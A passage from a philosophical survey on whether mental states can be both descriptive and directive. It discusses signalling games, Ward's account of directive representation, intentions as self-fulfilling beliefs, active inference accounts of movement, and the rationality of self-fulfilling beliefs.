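The same ambiguity appears in a mathematical model that the American philosopher David Lewis introduced in his 1969 book *Convention*. *Communication and Representation* (2020) treats it as a minimal model of communication in general, and also considers signalling inside organisms. One player, the sender, sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both players get the same payoff. Suppose that a leopard is near in one state and an eagle is near in the other, and that each state occurs half the time.

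| | Receiver climbs a tree | Receiver looks up |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 1 | 0 |
| Eagle | 0 | 1 |

The sender has four possible strategies. Two use a different signal for each predator, and two always send the same signal. The receiver also has four, which makes sixteen combinations. In two of them the players always succeed, and in two they always fail because the receiver responds to each signal as if it meant the other predator. In the other twelve, at least one player always does the same thing, and they succeed half the time.

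The players don't need to understand anything to arrive at a successful combination. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes one way they could learn it. The sender has an urn for each state of the world, with a ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with a ball for each act. Each round, both players draw a ball from the appropriate urn, do what it specifies and put it back. If they succeed, each adds a matching ball to that urn, so over many rounds successful choices become more likely. Evolution can also produce successful signalling. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports that with two equally likely states, a standard evolutionary model almost surely ends in perfect signalling. With more states, or states that aren't equally likely, a population can get stuck with partial communication.

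Once the players signal perfectly, the sender uses one signal if and only if there is a leopard, and the receiver climbs a tree if and only if it gets that signal. We could translate the signal as "there is a leopard" or as "climb a tree", and the game gives us no reason to prefer either. William Harms says such signals have "primitive content", which combines the condition they track with the behaviour they motivate. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, likewise finds that the meanings that evolve in these games look like hybrids of assertions and directives. These hybrids closely resemble Millikan's pushmi-pullyus.

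Lewis suggested that the difference between an indicative signal ("this is so") and an imperative one ("do this") depends on who has to deliberate. A signal is indicative if the sender reports what she sees and the receiver has to work out what to do, and imperative if the sender works that out and the receiver just acts. Huttegger applies this to animals, counting any process that turns information into an output as deliberation. When vervet monkeys hear the snake call, they stand up and look around before deciding what to do, so he reads the call as indicative. When they hear the leopard call, they run straight up a tree, so he reads that one as imperative.

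California ground squirrels fit the proposal even better. They seem to have one alarm call for birds of prey and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes use the "ground" call for a distant hawk and the "air" call for a nearby ground predator. These uses make sense if the "ground" call means that there is time to assess the threat and the "air" call means that the other squirrels should act at once, but they look like errors if the calls stand for kinds of predator.

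In Huttegger's version of the game, each player also chooses whether to deliberate. In one state of the world, the players get the payoff only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts immediately, and in the other, only if they do the reverse. They do best when one signal is imperative and the other indicative.

Kevin Zollman objects that each of these signals still carries perfect information about both the state and the act. An indicative should specify how things are and leave open what to do, while an imperative should do the opposite. Chen describes the alternative game Zollman designed to achieve this, which has one sender and two receivers who must always do different things.

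Zollman's account distinguishes indicative from imperative signalling systems, and roadworks on a single-lane road can illustrate the difference. A worker at each end holds a board that can be turned to "stop" or "go", and a foreman who knows which end has traffic waiting sends them messages by radio. If he sends both workers the same message, "north" or "south", the system is indicative. The message identifies where the traffic is, but one worker responds to it with "stop" and the other with "go". If he instead sends "stop" to one worker and "go" to the other, the system is imperative. Each message determines what the worker who hears it will do, but it doesn't show where the traffic is unless we also know which worker received it.

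This gives an attractive result without mentioning deliberation, but it depends on averaging over both workers. The worker at the north end hears "go" exactly when traffic is waiting there, so for her the message still carries perfect information about both the road and her own act. Whether a signal counts as a command on this account therefore depends on how the whole group uses it, and it isn't obvious how to apply that to a single inner state with a single consumer.

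Chen adds that neither game pairs an indicative with an imperative about the same thing, as English does with "The door is closed" and "Close the door." In Chen's own game, each message has two parts. The first part indicates whether the receiver can choose the right act from the second part alone or must also check something that only the receiver can observe. Chen reads the first part as a marker of command or report. In simulations, about a third of the players who reached one of the best kinds of outcome used messages in which each part had a clear meaning of its own. Chen concedes that the marker could itself be read as a description of the kind of situation the players are in. The choice between reading a signal as "this is so" and reading it as "do this" therefore arises again for the marker.

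### Commands and mere triggers

All of these proposals concern what kind of content the signal has, and assume that it represents something. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks what makes a directive state a representation at all. The philosopher William Ramsey had raised the corresponding problem for descriptive states. Our immune system reliably responds to infections, he noted, but we wouldn't say that its role is to represent them. Ward calls the directive counterpart of such a detector a trigger, a state that reliably brings about a specific behaviour. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen, but they aren't commands to the blood. A motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract when it fires, and Ward thinks we add nothing by saying that it represents the instruction "contract".

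She proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. In one of her examples, a person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour, visit the farmers' market or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash he has. Attributing content to his intention explains how he would get the ingredient in such varied circumstances. A state in the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in preparing movements, can similarly lead a monkey to grasp objects of different shapes with different combinations of fingers.

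The contribution must be specific, meaning roughly that fine changes to the state produce fine changes in the outcome. This excludes the states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced while she throws a ball, because they help with almost everything else as well as the throw. The state also needn't ever actually produce the outcome in more than one way, as long as it would do so if, for instance, the monkey lost a finger or something blocked its arm.

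By this standard the darkroom controller represents nothing, even though it passes the intervention test perfectly, because it can darken the room only by closing the shutter. Ward draws the same conclusion about the Watt governor, whose spinning arms control a steam engine's throttle valve, because the arms can open the valve only through one set of linked parts. If the controller could also draw a curtain or switch off a lamp when the shutter jammed, it would make sense to say that it represented the room's being dark.

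Ward defends this against a rival proposal by Carolyn Price. On one reading of Price's proposal, a system has goals when the same movement serves different functions on different occasions. A person may raise an arm to wave or to shield her eyes, so we have to mention her goal to explain why she raised it. Ward objects that a bacterium's tail also serves different functions, such as finding food and escaping danger, however simple the bacterium is inside. Whether a state represents something should depend partly on how the system works internally.

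Ward's own condition faces a problem about how to count behaviours. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are different behaviours, the heart has more than one way to circulate blood and counts as a representation after all. Ward considers two replies. One is that the purpose of the explanation determines which differences matter, but then whether something is a representation depends on who is explaining it and why. The other is that two behaviours are different only if a consumer treats them differently, which she admits may be circular or may just move the problem. She also points out that accounts of perception face the same difficulty, since one can always divide stimuli more finely.

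Ward argues that her account doesn't contradict the signalling literature, where many philosophers think that a signal is more imperative the more tightly it is tied to one act. Those philosophers, she says, are sorting signals that they already take to be representations. If a tight connection made something a representation, the heart would be a sender and the blood a receiver that always obeyed. The two approaches can also agree in part, because a state may be tightly connected to an outcome but only loosely to the movements that produce it.

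Neuroscientists often say that states that can't produce flexible behaviour represent motor commands and goals, and Ward accepts that her view makes many of these descriptions wrong. She thinks this is a strength. Calling a state a representation should explain something that an ordinary causal description doesn't, and surveys suggest that scientists are often unsure when to use the word "representation" even for sensory states.

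Ward's condition can be used to distinguish a resolve from an opinion in Bob's case, where the response function is the same for both. If Bob has resolved to reach the other side and the edge starts to crumble, he will look for a narrower place or throw a rope across, so his resolve can produce the same outcome in different ways. If his confidence helps only by steadying his feet, it can get him across in only one way, and is therefore a trigger as far as the crossing is concerned.

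A candidate's confidence that she will win is a harder case. It might steady her voice, attract donors and bring out volunteers, and if one of these failed, the others might still be enough for her to win. On a purely causal account, it is hard to deny that her confidence directs her to win, even if it is also her honest opinion of her chances. Ward allows that one state can be both descriptive and directive, and she notes that a teleosemantic version of her view would require the state to have the function of bringing about the outcome. On that version, the candidate's confidence would not be directive if its effects on the campaign were only side effects. But selection may have favoured some confident beliefs for such effects, as Papineau supposed of people who go into a fight believing that they won't get hurt.

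## Can a prediction of one's own action be what produces it?

A woman who decides to go to the shop usually expects to go. She doesn't have to study her past behaviour to form this expectation, because her decision will take her there. Millikan suspected that a human intention both describes what someone will do and directs her to do it. Some philosophers go further and say that an intention is a belief about one's own action that helps make itself true. Some neuroscientists give a similar-sounding account of bodily movement, in which the brain raises an arm by predicting that the arm is up.

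### Knowledge that causes its object

Anscombe, who devised the story of the shopper and the detective, held that people have a special kind of knowledge of their own actions. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, states Anscombe's thesis as the conditional that if someone is doing something intentionally, she knows that she is doing it. Kieran Setiya illustrates this with a man who hums Beethoven's Ninth and has no idea that he is driving his wife crazy. Because he doesn't know he is doing it, he isn't doing it intentionally.

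The woman on her way to the shop doesn't learn what she is doing by watching herself, though someone following her would have to work it out from the evidence. Anscombe thought modern philosophers couldn't explain this, because they assumed that facts always come first and that knowledge copies them. She took her description of practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands" from Thomas Aquinas, and Schwenkler traces the idea back to Aristotle in *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'*.

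"Cause" here can mean an efficient cause, which brings something about, as a push opens a door, or what Aristotle called a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Someone moving a pen across paper may be signing a contract or testing the pen, depending partly on what she takes herself to be doing. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on Anscombe's book *Intention*, argues that Anscombe meant both kinds of cause. The formal kind helps explain why people have such authority about what they are doing, but it can't move the hand, so the action also needs an efficient cause.

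### Intention as a self-fulfilling belief

In 1971 the British philosopher Paul Grice argued that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. He imagined a man who announces that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man should have said from the start that he would go if he wasn't in prison.

Wanting to go to a concert isn't evidence that one will get there, so the belief that one will go needs other support. On Grice's account, a person who intends an action wills it and believes that willing it will lead to the action. That belief can rest on ordinary evidence about how reliably willing leads to action, and the willing produces the action.

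The American philosopher David Velleman combined the two parts in his 1989 book *Practical Reflection*. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention*, he defines an intention as an expectation that fulfils itself, that the agent holds because they want it fulfilled, and that represents itself as being of this kind. The requirement of a desire excludes cases such as insomnia. A man convinced that he won't fall asleep may stay awake because of that conviction, but he doesn't intend to, because his conviction doesn't come from a wish to stay awake.

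Velleman argues that an expectation can move someone to act because people want to understand what they are doing. He describes someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue, suddenly can't remember why, and stops. The same desire to understand gives a woman who expects to walk home a motive to walk, because she wouldn't understand what she was doing if she found herself on a bus. If her other reasons for walking and for taking the bus are evenly balanced, expecting to do either could decide which she does, and Velleman thinks she may form whichever expectation she likes.

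The same motive should operate when people expect to do something they would rather not do. A smoker's expectation of giving in tonight would make giving in slightly more likely. Velleman's definition doesn't count this expectation as an intention, because the smoker doesn't hold it out of a desire for it to come true. That seems right, but the definition excludes the smoker's case only because it requires that desire as well as a self-fulfilling belief.

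Setiya's account doesn't rely on the wish for self-understanding. He holds that an intention is a belief that can itself motivate. The agent believes that she is going to act, and that she will do so because of this very belief. Marušić and Schwenkler instead argue, in *Intending is Believing*, that to intend to do something is just to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. "I'm going to be sick" usually rests on evidence about one's stomach, while "I'm going for a walk" usually rests on reasons for walking.

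These accounts explain why a person's intentions must be consistent with each other, while her desires need not be. A woman can want to be in Leeds at noon and also want to be in London at noon, but she can't rationally intend both. If intentions are beliefs, that is because she can't rationally believe that she will be in both places at noon. They also explain how intentions help people to plan. She buys a ticket and arranges to meet a friend in Leeds because she expects to be there.

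### Ten carbon copies

Davidson raised what Özaltun calls the most influential criticism of Anscombe's thesis. A man writes on a stack of paper with carbon sheets in between, pressing hard to make ten legible copies. He has no idea whether the pressure reaches the bottom sheet. If all ten copies come out legible, he made them intentionally, but he didn't know that he was making them, or even believe it. The objection applies equally to the view that intending is believing.

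The American philosopher Michael Bratman, who thinks of intentions as parts of plans, gives his own examples of people who intend to do something without believing they will. One man intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to ride home without thinking. Another intends to move a tree that has fallen across his drive, but isn't sure that he can.

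Perhaps these people only intend to try. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame raise the question of whether Davidson's examples really involve the relevant intentions. This reply is reasonable for the fallen tree but works less well for the bookshop, because the cyclist knows he can stop there and intends to. He only doubts that he will remember.

Alonso (2020) attributes to Setiya and David Pears the weaker view that intention involves partial belief. On Setiya's version, someone who does a thing intentionally must believe that he is doing it, be more confident of it than he would otherwise be, or be doing it by means of something else that meets this condition. The copier meets it because he is sure that he is pressing hard, and he is more confident of making ten copies than he would be if he were writing normally.

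This fits the examples, but it gives up much of what made the theory attractive. Suppose the copier's credence in ten legible copies is 0.3. His credence that at least one will be illegible is then 0.7, but he doesn't intend that. The rise in confidence doesn't identify his aim either, because pressing hard also makes him more confident that his hand will ache. Partial belief also doesn't explain why intentions must be consistent. The woman could consistently have a credence of 0.4 that she will be in Leeds at noon and 0.4 that she will be in London, but it would be irrational for her to intend both.

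Davidson's other argument is that the reasons for intending to do something seem to differ from the reasons for believing one will do it. A toothache is a reason to go to the dentist, but it may be poor evidence that one will go. Marušić and Schwenkler's theory includes this difference, since they hold that practical reasoning is what makes this kind of belief rational. Someone who finds that hard to accept can hold the weaker view that an intention requires both a belief and something directive.

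### When the agent does something else

If an intention is a belief, a person who doesn't do what she intends has believed something false. Anscombe thought the mistake could instead be in what the person does, as when a shopper picks up margarine though his list says butter.

Suppose a technician thinks "I'm pressing the green button" while her finger is landing on the red one. If she notices in time, she will move her finger and keep her intention, because her action was mistaken. Her thought was also false. These two judgments are compatible because one is about the action and the other is about the belief, and either can be true without the other.

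| What happens | Was the expectation false? | Did the action fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The technician expects to press the green button, but her finger slips to the red one | Yes | Yes |
| The cyclist doubts that he will remember the bookshop, and rides past it | No | Yes |
| A guest expects to go to a party, then decides to stay at home | Yes | No |

The cyclist is a difficult case for anyone who identifies intentions with beliefs, because he failed to do what he intended but wasn't wrong about what he would do.

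### How a prediction could raise an arm

In active inference, a theory developed by the British neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and both perception and movement reduce the difference between the prediction and the input. *The Anatomy of Inference* describes two ways to do this. The brain can revise its prediction to match the input, or it can use the difference to drive a movement that makes the input match the prediction.

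*Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) explains how the second way could work. Suppose a woman's arm is hanging at her side and she is about to raise it. Her motor cortex sends her spinal cord a prediction of the signals that sensors in her muscles would send if the arm were already up. The sensors are still signaling the muscles' actual length. Circuits in the spinal cord subtract one signal from the other, and the difference activates motor neurons that contract the muscles. As the arm rises, the sensors' signals get closer to the prediction, until there is no difference left to drive further movement.

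The knee-jerk reflex works in much the same way. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle suddenly stretches, the signal from its sensors no longer matches the predicted length, and the leg kicks. This mismatch arises because the signal changes while the prediction stays the same, whereas in a voluntary movement the prediction changes first.

On the more usual view, the brain works out which muscles to contract and sends them commands. In active inference, the descending signal specifies the consequences of the movement, and reflexes produce the contractions. Adams and colleagues cite experiments in which half a second of electrical stimulation in a monkey's motor cortex moved its arm to a particular place, wherever the arm started. The method is controversial because the stimulation may override the brain's normal activity.

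If the result holds up, the signal can produce the same outcome through different movements, which is Ward's condition for a directive representation. But the signal need not be a prediction, since an instruction about where to put the hand would have the same effect.

### Why the senses must count for less

While the woman's arm is still hanging down, her senses give her good evidence that it isn't raised. If her brain followed this evidence, it would abandon the prediction before her arm moved.

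Active inference deals with this through precision, which is the weight that a signal gets according to how reliable the brain takes it to be. In a simple version, the brain's estimate of the arm's position is an average of the prediction and the report, weighted by their precisions. Suppose the prediction is 60° and the senses report 0°. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the report, the estimate is

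(9 × 60 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 54°,

and the reflexes receive a signal to bring the arm most of the way up. If the report has nine times the precision of the prediction, the estimate is only 6°. A brief prediction would then be over before the arm had got far.

Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, simulated an agent with a prior belief that it was briefly exerting a force. When the precision of its senses fell during the movement, the agent acted as the belief predicted. When sensory precision stayed high, the agent confidently concluded that nothing was happening and hardly moved. Across a range of settings, the movement reached about half its full size when the sensory evidence and the prior belief had equal precision.

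People do seem to sense less while they move. They can't easily tickle themselves, and they rate a touch as less intense if they produce it. In force-matching experiments, people try to reproduce a force they have just felt, either by pressing directly on themselves or by using a robot. They press harder when pressing directly, presumably because a force they produce themselves feels weaker. People with schizophrenia show less of this effect, so they match the force more accurately.

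An older explanation is that the brain uses a copy of its motor command to predict the touch, and a touch feels weak when it matches the prediction. Brown and colleagues object that people also become less sensitive to touches that an experimenter applies during a movement, or up to 400 milliseconds before it starts. The brain couldn't have predicted these touches from its own motor command. This is good evidence that sensitivity drops generally around movement, as active inference requires. However, a brain that moved the arm by ordinary commands could also lower its sensitivity while doing so.

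More recent work makes the word "prediction" look less important. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, describe these predictions as set points, like the temperature on a thermostat, and explain that they needn't be about the future. They cite neurological disorders as support. Damage to the pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord produces exaggerated reflexes, as expected if the pathway normally lowers the gain on the spinal mismatch. Some patients who can no longer sense where their limbs are make slow, involuntary movements when they hold out their arms and close their eyes. Parr and colleagues suggest that the descending predictions are then moving the muscles with no feedback to correct them.

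These observations support feedback control around a set point, but they don't show that the set point is a belief. Setting a thermostat to 20° in a cold room doesn't give it a false belief about the temperature.

### Can one state be both belief and desire?

Some supporters of active inference conclude that the brain has no separate desires. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that desires are predictions of various kinds, some of which bring about actions, and that a single kind of state serves as both belief and desire. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, think this loses a distinction that psychologists need. One state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug. Precision can make the state work as a desire, but only by making it less sensitive to the evidence that would correct it as a belief.

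If predicting an action is what produces it, a person would have to stop perceiving her movement until it was over, yet she can adjust her reach midway when something unexpectedly disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) takes up the same objection, since people monitor and correct their actions as they carry them out. Such corrections seem to require representing both where the hand is now and where it should go.

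Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the nervous system may not distinguish belief from desire, but they object to removing the distinction at every level. They also point to addiction, in which people can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug that they expect not to enjoy. The objection seems decisive against a theory with only one state per limb, but less so against one that allows several predictions at once. A defender could say that one prediction tracks the hand while another drives it. Belief and desire would then still differ, but as two kinds of prediction.

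### The dark room

A second dispute starts from the objection that a creature whose brain works only to reduce surprise would seem to do best by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026) discusses a recent version of this objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The reply given there is that an observation is surprising only relative to a model of the world, and that model differs between species and between individuals.

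*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* puts the reply more formally. Entropy is the average uncertainty about what comes next, and it is low in a dark room because every moment is like the last. But the surprise of an observation is log(1/p), where p is the probability the creature's model gives it. If a person's model gives a whole day of darkness a probability of 1 in 1,000, that day has a surprise of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however uniform it is. A bat's model might give the same day a much higher probability, and so a lower surprise.

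Supporters sometimes call a person's predictions of food and light "optimistic". *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects to the word, because the same mechanism would lead a creature that expected to live in darkness to seek out a dark room. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call the predictions that take priority "first priors".

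The reply explains why people leave the room, but only if these predictions resist evidence. If the person's model learned from experience in the ordinary way, a long enough stay would teach her to expect darkness, and she would lose her reason to leave. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, describes a difficulty that Colin Klein raises. Suppose someone drinks because she predicts that she drinks water when she is thirsty. She must keep this prediction even when she goes thirsty for a while, or it would never get her to drink. But she must drop it at once if she learns that the water is contaminated. She could add an exception for contamination, but she would need similar exceptions for nearly every situation she might meet. It is much simpler to say that she keeps her beliefs about thirst and stops wanting the water.

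### Preferences under another name

Junker and colleagues argue that a newer version of the theory already includes desires. In this version, the agent compares policies (possible courses of action) by their expected free energy. Free energy amounts to prediction error under some simplifying assumptions. A policy's expected free energy is the sum of its ambiguity, which is lower for policies that should reduce the agent's uncertainty, and its risk, which is lower for policies that should lead to outcomes the agent prefers. The agent is more likely to follow a policy with a lower total.

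In their example, an agent prefers to see red but only ever finds blue. Suppose its preferences take the form of a probability of 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue. The usual measure of risk is the divergence between the outcomes that a policy should produce and the preferred ones. If the agent stays where it is, it will certainly see blue, and the risk is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. If it goes through a door that leads to a red room half the time, the risk is

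0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits.

Other things being equal, the agent will probably go through the door. Meanwhile, it learns from experience that its surroundings are blue and stores this separately from its preference, which stays at 0.9. That number would be badly wrong as a forecast of what the agent will see, but it isn't wrong as a preference.

Some researchers have tried to make preferences follow experience too, by having an agent come to prefer whatever it observes most often. In their simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues conclude that preferences need their own learning rule. In a compatible view, Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argued in 2022 that calling any probability distribution a "belief" in the mathematics doesn't show that the state it describes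 is a belief in the everyday sense, and that active inference models of decisions contain terms for what an agent wants and how strongly. They added that active inference models of motor control needn't contain desires.

### Which predictions have to be true?

If the woman on her way to the shop learns that the road is flooded and she can't get there, she can't rationally go on intending to get there. On Velleman's account, this is because she would be holding a belief she knows to be false. Her expectation helps produce the trip, but it still has to be true, and her evidence about what she can do limits which expectations she may form.

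The prediction that raises an arm works differently. "I'm going to raise my arm" can be true before the arm moves, but a signal that the arm is already up is false until the movement ends. Sensory feedback conflicts with the signal from the start, and the arm rises only because the signal isn't revised to fit the feedback. Adams and colleagues write that such predictions should be fulfilled, not corrected. The signal matches the arm's position in the end, but only because the arm has moved to fit the signal, as a shopper fills a basket to fit a list. *Reflections on agranular architecture* suggests that "intentions" is a better name for these signals than "commands". If so, they are intentions in the sense of goals, not in Velleman's sense of beliefs about what one will do.

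In the newer version of active inference, the closest thing to Velleman's expectation is the probability that the agent gives to each of its own policies. The agent forms this forecast of what it will do by weighing what it prefers against what it believes, much as Marušić and Schwenkler think people arrive at intentions. If the agent then chooses among its policies with exactly those probabilities, the forecast will match the chances. But so would any other forecast that it acted on in the same way, just as any credence would have matched Bob's chance of crossing the chasm. Since these forecasts would all be equally accurate, which one the agent forms must depend in large part on its preferences.

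## Is it rational to believe something because believing it would make it true?

William James claimed that "faith in a fact can help create the fact". The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price took up this claim in a lecture, *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, and called such beliefs self-verifying. Price imagines a man who has to cross a small river on a narrow plank. He will probably fall in if he believes he will fall in, and probably get across if he believes he will get across. Price also mentions a newspaper report about golfers who lost because they expected to, and businessmen who make a slump more likely by expecting one.

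Price finds nothing mysterious in these cases, because ordinary steps connect the belief to the result. A man who thinks he can't cross the plank may not try, or fear may make him lose his balance. Belief is also never enough by itself, since the plank may break or the man may turn his head to look at a falcon. Price thinks overconfident people assume that expecting to succeed is enough, so a student who is sure of a first-class degree stops going to lectures.

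In many cases the effect doesn't require belief. A man may get across the plank by concentrating on the thought that he will, and then be surprised to find himself on the other side. A learner cyclist who keeps wondering whether he will hit an old lady may hit her, though he never believed he would. This weakens one practical argument for believing things on little evidence. If concentrating on a thought is enough to steady the man's feet, he can do so while keeping an open mind about whether he will get across.

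Sometimes, though, only belief will produce the result, and then we can ask whether believing would be rational. Most philosophers who study belief distinguish practical rationality, which depends on what a person wants, from epistemic rationality, which depends on her evidence. *Hyperstition as the Natural Enemy of Rationality*, a forum post, shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a man will become a millionaire if he believes he can, but will end up with a hundred billion dollars if he believes he can become a trillionaire. The second belief would make him richer, but it would be false, so any case for it has to appeal to what he wants. The first would be true, so it might be epistemically rational.

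### The argument for permission

The same post describes a box that has no diamond in it, but will have one if a certain person believes it does. Suppose she knows this. The argument that she may believe it goes as follows:

1. Belief aims at truth.
2. If she believed that the box contained a diamond, her belief would be true.
3. So if she held this belief, it would achieve the aim of belief.
4. So it is epistemically rational for her to believe that the box contains a diamond.

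The argument does not depend on her wanting a diamond, and it would work just as well if the box were going to contain a spider.

Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* lists several philosophers who accept arguments of this sort. One is the decision theorist James Joyce, who holds that believing something that was improbable beforehand is usually a failing, but needn't be when the belief helps make itself true.

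Velleman, whose theory of intention relies on self-fulfilling expectations, thinks that people have what he calls epistemic freedom in forming them. Evidence normally restricts what a person may believe because she will probably be wrong if she ignores it. When any of several beliefs would come true if she held it, she can ignore the evidence without that risk. She may then believe whichever she likes, and she can choose for practical reasons.

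This freedom would be of little use to people who can't choose what to believe. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody can, because a state acquired without regard to truth wouldn't be a belief. Rik Peels replies that a person who knows her belief will make itself true can form it at will without disregarding truth. *"Believing at will is possible" – or is it?* argues that this reply fails even if we grant Peels a weaker sense in which beliefs can be voluntary. But the belief could be rational even if nobody can form it at will. People usually can't choose to believe what they see, and those beliefs are still rational.

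### Can the same evidence permit opposite beliefs?

In an example from Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum, God offers to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will, and to keep it dry if you believe it won't. Either belief would certainly be true, so it seems you could justifiably hold either. This would refute uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence permits at most one attitude to a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement). Raleigh has also used self-fulfilling beliefs to argue for the opposing view, permissivism.

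Most disputes about permissivism concern evidence that is hard to weigh, as when two jurors hear the same witnesses and reach different verdicts. One of the jurors could always have made a mistake. In the Canberra case, nobody has made a mistake and the evidence is as clear as it could be. But the claims it clearly supports are conditional: it will rain if you believe it will, and it will stay dry if you believe it will. Permissivists need a further step from these conditionals to the claim that the evidence permits each belief.

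Anantharaman rejects that step in *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions*. On this view, epistemic rationality is about tracking truths that don't depend on the mind, so it doesn't govern how people form beliefs in self-fulfilling cases, and such cases can't be counterexamples to uniqueness. Anantharaman argues that forming a self-fulfilling belief feels different from forming an ordinary one, is guided by different norms and relates differently to the evidence. This is plausible in the Canberra case. Someone who wants to know whether it rained there yesterday will look for a weather report, but someone with God's offer has nothing to look up and is more likely to think about whether the farmers need rain.

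"Mind-independent" can't mean independent of everybody's beliefs, though, or standards of rationality would hardly apply to beliefs about other people. An example of Price's suggests a better restriction, that the fact be independent of the particular belief about it. A man hurries to the post-box because he believes that the last collection is at 5.45. The collection time depends on what post office officials believe about how long letters take to reach the station, but not on what he believes, so he can be right or wrong about it in the ordinary way. The Canberra belief is different because the weather depends on that very belief.

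Even with this restriction, it seems too strong to say that epistemic rationality doesn't apply to such cases. At most, forming the belief could be exempt. Suppose you come to believe that it will rain, and you know that you believe it. You then have conclusive evidence that it will rain. If you then doubted that it would, you would be ignoring that evidence, which is an ordinary epistemic mistake.

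### Acquiring a true belief and believing what is true

Antill makes a similar point about someone who is still making up her mind. Once she holds a belief that she knows to be self-fulfilling, she has good evidence for it. While she is still undecided, she will be right whatever she comes to believe, so she has no reason to believe the proposition rather than disbelieve it.

He objects that epistemic freedom confuses acquiring a true belief with believing what is true. The two usually go together. A woman who wants a true belief about whether the chemist is open has to find out whether it is. But someone with God's offer can be sure of acquiring a true belief about the weather in Canberra without finding out anything about it.

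Someone who asks herself whether to believe that it will rain is trying to work out whether it will rain. The fact that she would be right if she believed it doesn't answer that question, especially as she would also be right if she believed the opposite. Learning that believing in rain would put her in a good mood doesn't help either. Antill concludes that if the aim of belief is to settle whether the proposition is true, then believing it for practical reasons of this kind is both impossible and impermissible.

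This shows a gap in the argument for permission. The diamond belief achieves the aim if "belief aims at truth" means only that believers should end up with true beliefs. But if it means that they should work out what is true and believe that, then the fact that a belief would be true once held doesn't show that forming it would achieve the aim.

Antill argues in his 2016 dissertation that people should choose among self-fulfilling beliefs by asking which outcome would be best, rather than suspend judgement. A baby's belief that she will be fed may prompt a parent to feed her, and Antill thinks she ought to believe it because she is hungry. He also thinks a teacher whose expectations affect how her students perform ought to believe that they will do well, because doing well would improve their lives.

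He reconciles this with his objection by distinguishing two kinds of reason. A pragmatic reason shows that it would be good to have a belief, while an optimistic reason shows that it would be good if the belief were true. Suppose a farmer near Canberra receives God's offer. She has a pragmatic reason to expect rain if expecting it would help her sleep, and an optimistic reason if rain would save her crop.

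Ordinarily it would be wishful thinking to conclude that it will rain because the crop needs it. But God's offer lets the farmer settle whether it rains, so she can reason about the weather much as she would about whether to go to the shop. The crop needs rain, so it is to rain, so it will. On Antill's account, she works out what will happen by deciding it. He counts her optimistic reason as an epistemic one because it answers the question of whether it will rain, and the answer will be true.

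The proposal has much in common with Marušić and Schwenkler's view that an intention is a belief based on practical reasoning. It also explains how the farmer can form a belief when she has none, which the mere guarantee that her belief would be true doesn't explain. Antill's further claim, that failing to believe what would be best is an epistemic failing, is harder to accept. A gloomy farmer who always believed the worst in such cases would be right every time, just like the hopeful one. The reliability of this kind of reasoning may show that the hopeful farmer is allowed to use it, but it doesn't show that the gloomy farmer has made an epistemic mistake. Her belief makes her crop fail, but that seems to be a different kind of mistake.

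### A terrible day at work

Marxen thinks the argument for permission gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Suppose you wouldn't normally replace your toothbrush for another month, but you know that if you strongly believed you would never use it again, you would throw it away. The belief would then be true, but it would be odd to say that it is rational for you to believe it now.

Marxen supports this judgement by appealing to a link between belief and action. If it is rational for someone to believe a proposition, then it is rational for her to do whatever would be rational given that the proposition is probably true. For example, Evan is driving to a friend's house when Rishonda, who has an excellent sense of direction, tells him that the next exit is fastest. Her word makes it rational for him to believe this. Taking the exit makes sense if it is probably fastest, so it is rational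 for him to take it.

The principle concerns what Evan has good reason to believe rather than what he believes. If he distrusts Rishonda's advice only because he is sexist, he may believe another exit is faster, but it still isn't rational for him to drive past this one.

Marxen includes the word "probably" because of a case adapted from Jessica Brown. Liz's parents have told her that she was born in England, and it is rational for her to believe them. Someone then offers her a bet in which she wins a dollar if she was born there and loses her home if she wasn't. She should take the bet if it were certain that she was born in England, but it isn't, so she should refuse. Rational belief therefore doesn't allow a person to act as if a proposition were certain, but Marxen thinks it does allow her to act as if it were probable.

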